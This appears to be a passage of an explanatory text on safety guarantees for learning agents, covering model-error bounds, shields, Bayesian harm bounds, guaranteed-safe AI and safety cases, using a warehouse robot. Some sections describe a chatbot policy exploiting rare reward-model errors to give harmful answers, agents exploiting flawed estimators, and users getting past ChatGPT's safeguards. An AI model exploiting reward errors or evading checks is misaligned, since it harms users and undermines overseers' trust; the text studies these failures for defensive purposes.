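Later versions of the lemma measure the error in each next-state distribution as a whole, which gives much tighter bounds. If the model has the right rewards and each is between 0 and 1, the error in the expected total over T steps is at most ηT(T − 1)/2. This grows with the square of the horizon because the expected reward after t moves can be off by tη, and the bound is the sum of these errors. The error in the chance of at least one collision grows only as Tη, because a run counts once however many collisions it has.

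With η = 10⁻⁴ and T = 1,000, the standard bound is about 50, and the largest possible total is 1,000. Lobel and Parr reduce the bound only slightly, to 48. If η rises to 0.01, the standard bound is 4,995, which is useless because it exceeds the largest possible total, while theirs is 900. Their bound is the best possible, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further improvement must come from how engineers train the model.

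### How much data a small η takes

If an action can lead to k different states, learning their probabilities to within η in total variation takes on the order of k/η² tries, according to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020). Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives simple proofs of this and similar results. Greater confidence is again cheap, since it adds only a term of order ln(1/δ)/η². For ten possible next states, the approximate numbers are:

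| η | Largest error in a probability over 1,000 moves | Tries for each action in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 63% | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.5% | 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% | 100 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 10¹⁹ |

A small warehouse with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 state-action combinations to learn. Reaching η = 10⁻⁴ for all of them would take 400 billion moves, or 400 million shifts. These figures assume the probabilities that are hardest to estimate, and actions with nearly certain results take fewer tries.

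Testing a single policy directly takes far less data. The engineers need only 29 clean shifts to show with 95 percent confidence that q is at most 0.1. But an accurate model covers every policy at once, including those the agent has not learned yet.

*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* also points out that if the number of possible outcomes is infinite, no fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution. A robot that navigates by camera is in practice close to this case, so its engineers need a further assumption, such as the limit on roughness that SafeOpt and ActSafe use.

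### Shields that learn their model

The shield can also allow for errors in the model directly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a confidence interval for each transition probability and uses the union bound to limit the chance that any interval is wrong. It then calculates β with the least favourable probabilities inside the intervals. If all the intervals hold with 95 percent confidence, then with the same confidence every policy the shield accepts meets the safety limit in the real environment.

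They compared this robust shield with one that treats the observed frequencies as exact. With small and medium samples, an agent using the simpler shield earned good rewards but often missed the required level of safety. An agent using the robust shield met that level whenever they could build the shield. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals too wide to build one. As the samples grew towards 20,000 for each state and action, the agent's reward came close to what it earned with a perfect model.

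The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Each safety figure comes from 45 test episodes, 15 in each of three training runs. Even with no failures, 45 episodes would show only that the failure rate is below about 6.4 percent.

In this design, a poor model reduces the agent's reward but does not make the agent unsafe. The researchers' bound on the lost reward again includes Tη. The user must also supply either the set of possible transitions or the smallest transition probability, as with the earlier algorithms for "eventually" objectives.

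The samples came from a simulator, where accidents are harmless. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead collect samples while the agent learns, and update the shield as the estimates improve. In their example, an action's chance of leading to an unsafe state is somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, and the user will accept 20. An optimistic shield allows the action, while a robust shield blocks it, so the agent may never collect the data that would show it to be safe. To keep learning, their agent ignores the shield and acts at random on 5 percent of its moves, so the shield cannot guarantee safety during training.

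In two of the five test environments, agents trained without a shield ended with policies that failed in 40 and 99 percent of episodes, even though the researchers penalised failures. With the standard adaptive shield, the final policies failed in 0 and about 4 percent of episodes. But in an aircraft task, the final policies failed in about 8 percent of episodes, although the shield was meant to block actions with a risk above 5 percent. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept the agent there because there was too little data on the alternatives. The standard version used narrower intervals without a statistical guarantee, because those with a guarantee sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

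How far a shield looks ahead also matters. In the environment with the 40 percent failure rate, the agent has to choose between two roads that each take 100 steps. A shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and the failure rate stayed at 40 percent. When the shield looked ahead 100 steps or more, the failure rate fell to zero.

Other shields replace the model with a critic, a neural network that estimates risk directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the chance that the agent will complete a whole sequence of actions safely. Training was considerably safer than with a shield that looks only a step or so ahead, and the agent did just as well at its task. Engineers then have to allow for errors in the critic instead of the model. In *ProSh* (2025), another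 such method, the formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory mainly covers environments in which nothing happens by chance.

### Optimising a policy against a learned model

The Tη bound requires η to bound the model's error for every state and action the policy might use. Engineers usually know only a model's average error on their data, and this average can be very misleading once they optimise a policy against the model.

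Suppose the engineers train a model to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous, and only 1 in 10,000 of their records shows the robot reversing out of an aisle. If the model wrongly rates reversing as safe but is right about everything else, it is wrong on 0.01 percent of the data. But if reversing saves time, an agent that looks for the fastest policy with no predicted danger will reverse on every trip, so the model will be wrong on every trip.

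In a post on the forum LessWrong, Lukas summarises a 2025 paper, written with Leon Lang and four others, that analyses this problem for learned reward functions. They measure harm by regret, here the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call a data distribution safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution, a policy optimal for that model has regret below a chosen limit L.

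If the data cover every state and action, a small enough ε always makes them safe. But the ε that their theorem requires is at most

(share of the data showing the rarest state-action pair) × L / √2.

If the rarest pair makes up one millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the range of possible rewards. Lukas and colleagues show that this condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

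They also prove a converse. Suppose a policy has high regret, and the states and actions it uses make up less than a fraction ε of the data. Then some reward model has an average error of at most ε but makes that policy look best. This model only has to be accurate on the rest of the data and give the bad policy's actions a very high reward. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies (100 when ε = 0.01) that use entirely different states and actions, no data distribution is safe, because none can cover all of them well enough.

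Their example is a chatbot that has to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some will be very rare in the training data. A reward model can rate such an answer highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the chatbot may then learn to give it. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the researchers prove that high regret is still possible if the original model is unlikely enough to give the harmful answers. The cost model in High-Confidence Safe RLHF could fail in the same way, and the final test would not reveal the failure because the same cost model scores the responses.

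This worst-case result shows that a bad reward model can have a low error, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case in many settings. Engineers can limit the error by restricting the policy. If the policy uses no state-action pair more than r times as often as it appears in the data, the reward model's average error under that policy is at most r times its error on the data. With r = 100, an error of 0.0001 could grow to at most 0.01.

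### Checking many models at once

A system can keep many models instead of relying on one, and act cautiously when they disagree. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that does this before each action. The paper calls the models theories and assumes that one of them is true.

The system is like a committee in which each member has a different theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could approve a fatal action if the correct member is outvoted. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm, it will never underestimate the risk. But someone can almost always think of a theory in which an action is disastrous, so the committee needs a rule for which theories it can ignore.

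The system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive to get a posterior probability. The cautious-theory bound works as follows:

1. One divided by the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.
2. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
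3. If α is less than δ times the prior on the true theory, the kept set always includes the true theory with probability at least 1 − δ, because the combined posterior can never exceed 1.
4. The highest probability of harm under any kept theory is then an upper limit on the true probability. The system blocks the action if this limit is above a threshold C.

For 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵.

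Suppose the robot has three theories about the unfamiliar ramp. The first, with a posterior of 90 percent, is that the ramp is sound. The second, with 9 percent, is that it has a 1 percent chance of collapse. The third, with 1 percent, is that it has a 50 percent chance. If C were 2 percent, using the average risk of 0.59 percent would allow the robot onto the ramp. With α = 0.05, the system drops the third theory and puts the risk at 1 percent, which is also acceptable. With α = 0.001, it keeps all three, puts the risk at 50 percent, and blocks the ramp.

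Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is on the list, but also makes the system more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the system needs stronger evidence before it can ignore a false alarm.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. If the system then selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, the true probability of harm will be no higher than the selected theory's prediction. The proof does not give the amount of data needed, and a learning agent's observations are rarely independent.

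### The exploding-bandit experiment

They tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms was described by ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features earned a reward, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. Random noise also affected each reward.

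If a reward went above a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended in a "death". Otherwise an episode lasted up to 25 steps, or until the rule blocked every arm. The arms with the highest rewards were therefore the most dangerous. The researchers chose this design to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each of several rules for blocking actions:

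| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the true theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no deaths when C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1 |
| Use the average risk over all theories | No deaths at small C; frequent deaths at larger C, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Cautious-theory bound, α near 1 | Few actions blocked and frequent deaths; more reward up to a point |
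| Cautious-theory bound, α near 0 | Almost every action blocked; few deaths and little reward |
| Simpler bound for independent data | About as cautious as the cautious-theory bound with a low α |

At intermediate values of α, the cautious-theory bound did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But at δ = 0.05, the guarantee applies only when α is below 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, and with α that small the system blocks almost everything. With a large α, the system usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50 percent chance of exploding.

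Even the rule that used the true theory led to many deaths at C = 0.1, because C limits only the risk of each step. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action has a 0.1 chance of causing death, the chance of dying within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. By the union bound, setting C to 0.002 would keep the chance of death in a 25-step episode to at most 5 percent. For the warehouse robot, C would be 10⁻⁵, each move's equal share of the earlier risk budget, and every theory in the kept set would have to put the risk of the robot's next move below that.

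### Open problems with the Bayesian approach

Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before a real system could use these bounds. One is excessive caution, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, much as the adviser does in Kosoy's delegative learning.

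Computing the posteriors is another problem. The experiment had only 1,024 theories, but a realistic system would have far too many to check one by one and would have to search for the most alarming plausible theory before every action. The researchers propose training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and find these theories. But the networks will make errors, and an agent could learn to exploit those errors, just as a policy can exploit a flawed reward model. It is also unclear how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event whose probability a system can estimate.

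The bounds also fail if the true theory is not on the list, which is called misspecification. With independent data, the system will then settle on the theories that best predict its observations, but these may be wrong about harm. Suppose every theory on the robot's list assumes that people in the warehouse walk, and one day someone arrives on a scooter. The best theory may have predicted thousands of shifts almost perfectly and still badly underestimate the chance of a collision. A theory that correctly describes everything in the warehouse would be too large to work with, so the researchers hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations.

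Faulty records of harm cause a different problem. Suppose the robot learns about collisions from a switch in its bumper. One theory predicts when the robot will hit someone, and another predicts when the switch will record a hit. As long as the switch works, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. If the switch misses a collision, the data count against the theory about real collisions, even though that is the one the engineers care about.

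Before the first such fault, the set will very probably contain both theories if α is small enough. If tampering with the switch is also harmful under the theory about real collisions, the system can block an action that would disable the switch. After a fault, the theory about real collisions may lose so much probability that the system drops it, and the robot could then keep hitting people as long as the switch did not record the collisions.

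## Judging how much a guarantee says about the real world

A guarantee with a correct proof can still fail if one of its assumptions is false, for example because of a faulty bumper switch or a person on a scooter. The stated failure probability δ does not include the chance of a false assumption, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has to estimate that chance separately.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

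Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined calculations that put a very low probability on a catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A calculation of this kind gives the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. The full probability is

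P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that a flaw would still leave only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a report that claimed one in a trillion would leave the reader with almost the same risk.

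Ord and colleagues consider a one in a thousand chance of a flaw rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that if all biomedical journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated probability of disaster, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. When P(X | A) is one in a billion, almost any plausible value of P(X | ¬A) is higher, so doubt raises the total probability. If the argument instead implied that disaster was nearly certain, doubt would lower it.

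Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the problem is hopeless. One reply is that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all of them fail, and that people can accept a small remaining risk if the stakes allow it. For example, a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes, each needed only if the ones before it are wrong. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. Any that did not should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones. If black holes could lose their charge, the fast-growing kind would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

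The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are mistaken and readers should accept the one-in-a-billion figure. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory T, a model M and a calculation C. The argument is sound if the theory and model are adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

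P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include and their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculation works out the paths. History has examples of each kind of error:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
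- **Model.** In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out reactions involving lithium-7.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program supplied imperial units to another that expected metric ones.

Long arguments offer more chances for error. One analysis of an earlier accelerator took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. Other researchers later found that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe its destruction. By then the accelerator had been running for five years. The corrected risk estimate was also tiny, so a flawed argument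 can still have a true conclusion.

The theory behind the warehouse certificate is the statistics of repeated trials, and the calculation takes one line, so most of the doubt concerns the model, which treats shifts as independent draws from a fixed distribution. More elaborate guarantees move the doubt to other assumptions. The Tη bound allows for errors in transition probabilities, but only if η is right and the model includes every state that matters. The Bayesian rules for blocking actions depend on the true theory being among those considered.

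### When a smaller δ stops helping

Suppose the engineers think there is a 2 percent chance that some assumption behind the certificate is false, and that if it is, a shift would have a 50 percent chance of a collision. The second term of the formula is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. For the first term, they can use the earlier worst case, in which a wrongly certified robot collides in every shift.

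| Certified limit on q | δ | Clean shifts needed | Risk if the assumptions hold | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 299 | 5.95% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.001 | 688 | 1.10% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1,375 | 1.00% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 13,809 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 10⁻⁶ | 138,149 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 is well worth the extra shifts. Cutting it to one in a million doubles the length of the test but lowers the total by only 0.1 percentage points. Tightening the limit on q still helps after lowering δ has stopped making much difference, but no amount of testing under the same assumptions can bring the total below 1 percent.

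How small it is useful to make δ therefore depends on P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A). Once δ is a tenth of that product, which for this robot is δ = 0.001, eliminating it altogether would reduce the total by less than a tenth.

The 2 percent and the 50 percent are judgements, whereas δ is calculated. But even rough values help in deciding where to put effort. If the chance of a false assumption were 0.2 percent, the floor would be 0.1 percent and the stricter tests would be more worthwhile. If it were 20 percent, the engineers would do better to check the assumptions than to count more shifts.

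### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build the assumptions into an explicit model and prove that an AI system is safe within it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
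- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are too weak for powerful systems, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory.

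The proposal allows for different degrees of assurance, and grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Near the bottom | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
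| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A level 9 verifier produces a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, as the probabilistic shield does. The shield therefore scores well on verification, but the accuracy of its result depends on the transition probabilities that engineers give it. The 299-shift test has no world model, so its assumptions about the warehouse are implicit in the choice of test shifts.

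A verifier's result can include an allowance for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate this allowance the same way as the earlier (1 − η)^T bound, so engineers still have to justify the error rate they assume.

### The critics' case

Critics of this programme start by pointing out that a proof is about symbols. In 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

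The critics also argue that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, they say, would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation seems even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or what they will do with it.

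Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state of the world. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose inferring such facts from observations and allowing for the remaining uncertainty.

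Finally, a buyer has to know that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturing defect or a hidden software change would create a mismatch, so the critics expect that relying on any proof about a physical machine will require continual inspection of that machine.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. If every possible behaviour of the real system is also possible in the model, whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality.

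The warehouse engineers could use this idea to avoid predicting where people will walk. Suppose they assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. The robot needs half a second to stop and travels 0.3 metres in that time. If it starts braking whenever someone is within 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.3 metres, it will be stationary before anyone can touch it. This works for any path a person might take, but not for a scooter travelling at 6 metres per second. Allowing for scooters raises the distance to 3.3 metres, and in a busy aisle the robot might hardly move. Critics doubt that conservative models of complicated systems can avoid this problem.

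Defenders also say that the critics attack broader specifications than anyone has proposed. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee does not require proving that every other sequence is harmless. One defender proposes checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would need a model of a small patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

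The third reply is to monitor the system after release. A monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the main system will be safe for years. The guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks its conditions, which answers one sceptic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

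Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that they are likely to be true.

Both sides accept that a guarantee holds only relative to a model, and defenders concede that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots. Sceptics reasonably object that advocates cite well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. In a domain with well-tested science, P(¬A) may be small enough for a proof to add a lot. But nobody knows how to write a specification that covers the most worrying harms from a system that talks to millions of people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research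 Priorities* (2025) lists safety guarantees by design as a research area, and notes that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's outputs against a specification.

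In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI to work with its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that recent models had all exceeded expectations, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity.

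Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million to an open-source toolkit that helps AI agents write and check proofs, and now aims to make society more resilient to AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

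Neither reason is a finding that guarantees do not work, and ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. The approach also has its best record in software. In an earlier American programme, components with machine-checked proofs withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But the shift means ARIA will fund fewer tests of the claim critics doubt most, that guarantees can extend to the physical world. Energy grids and medical devices remain among its longer-term targets.

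The new plan also supports one of the critics' points, that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

### Using a certificate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A certificate can be part of that evidence, but the rest of the case has to connect it to the actual machine and workplace.

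*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the warehouse robot. A simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions. The developers tested it, then a separate team ran tests that the developers had not seen.

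| Test | Missions | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Separate team, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Separate team, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed on random starts but missed two requirements when it began near the obstacle, a weakness that the overall average had hidden. Imrie and colleagues advised returning to an earlier stage of development.

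The example has weaknesses of its own. A success rate of 60.2 percent in 1,000 missions shows with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is above about 57.7 percent. The limit on unsafe zones applied to each mission, but the reported figure was an average, which can be under 20 even if many missions exceed 20. All the tests used the same simulator, so they can't show whether it resembles the real world. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

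For the warehouse certificate, the engineers can start by listing each assumption, a way to check it before release, and a sign that it has failed:

| Assumption | Check before release | Warning sign in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts are independent | Look for near misses that cluster by day or by route | Several robots brake hard at once for the same reason |
| Later shifts resemble the test shifts | Compare staffing, layout and traffic with plans for the coming year | New vehicles, moved shelves, or a rise in hard stops |
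| The policy does not change | Record a digital fingerprint of the software | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| The records include every collision | Compare the bumper's log with camera footage | An injury report with no matching entry in the log |

Small doubts about each item add up. Under a rule in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that parallels the union bound, the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it. A doubt of 0.5 percent about each of these four items could produce the 2 percent chance of a false assumption in the earlier calculation.

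In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part had only seven components, but 95 percent confidence in its conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each one. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about the future, but they still recommend the exercise because it helps developers see which doubts matter most.

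### Watching for failed assumptions

A safety case can become invalid while the system is in use. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) point out that a safety case is valid only while the predictions behind it hold, and that engineers must revisit the argument when those predictions fail. They recommend monitoring for early signs of danger, because accident records reveal a problem only after someone is hurt.

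Accident records are also slow to reveal a change. If a change in the warehouse raised q to 5 percent, the engineers would need 59 shifts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one collision. Hard stops are far more frequent. Suppose the robot averaged 20 per shift during the test and now averages 30. Over five shifts, the engineers would count about 150 instead of 100. If stops are independent, that is about five standard deviations above the expected count, so the engineers could withdraw the robot within two days.

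A monitor can also act immediately. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, a car safety system that pairs a safety case with a detector for inputs unlike those the system was built for. When the detector finds one, it can keep the unreliable output from influencing the car. For a warehouse robot, the safe response might be to stop and call an employee.

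In the formula, monitoring lowers P(X | ¬A). If it catches nine out of ten failed assumptions before they can cause a collision, the 1 percent floor falls to 0.1 percent. The engineers would need evidence for that detection rate, though, and most monitors do not supply it. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that they typically report whether the system has broken a constraint, without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure.

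### Independent evidence

More test shifts of the same kind cannot reveal an error in an assumption they all share. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, trying to reach the same conclusion from a different theory or model, and assigning a separate team to find flaws. Barrett and colleagues want some of the people looking for flaws to come from outside the company. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call requires teams to state their assumptions and supply machine-checked proofs, after which a separate group attacks each system.

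Another kind of evidence comes from a simple safeguard that does not rely on the learned policy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a world model that a machine-learning system builds from camera images. They suggest adding a guard with a much simpler model, such as a radar-based emergency brake that covers only forward collisions on highways below a certain speed. Engineers can analyse such a guard by traditional methods, though it may brake unnecessarily.

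The warehouse robot's mechanical speed limiter and padded bumper, included in the harm budget, would supply a second argument, based on physics, that a collision will not cause a serious injury. If the test-based argument has a 2 percent chance of being flawed and the physical argument has a 5 percent chance, the chance that both are flawed is 0.1 percent, provided the flaws are independent.

The two safety arguments may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is hard to show how much diversity between arguments helps in a particular case. If the robot carries heavier loads than it did in the test, it will take longer to stop and hit harder, which undermines both arguments at once. The engineers should therefore add the load to their list of assumptions and have the robot weigh it before every trip.
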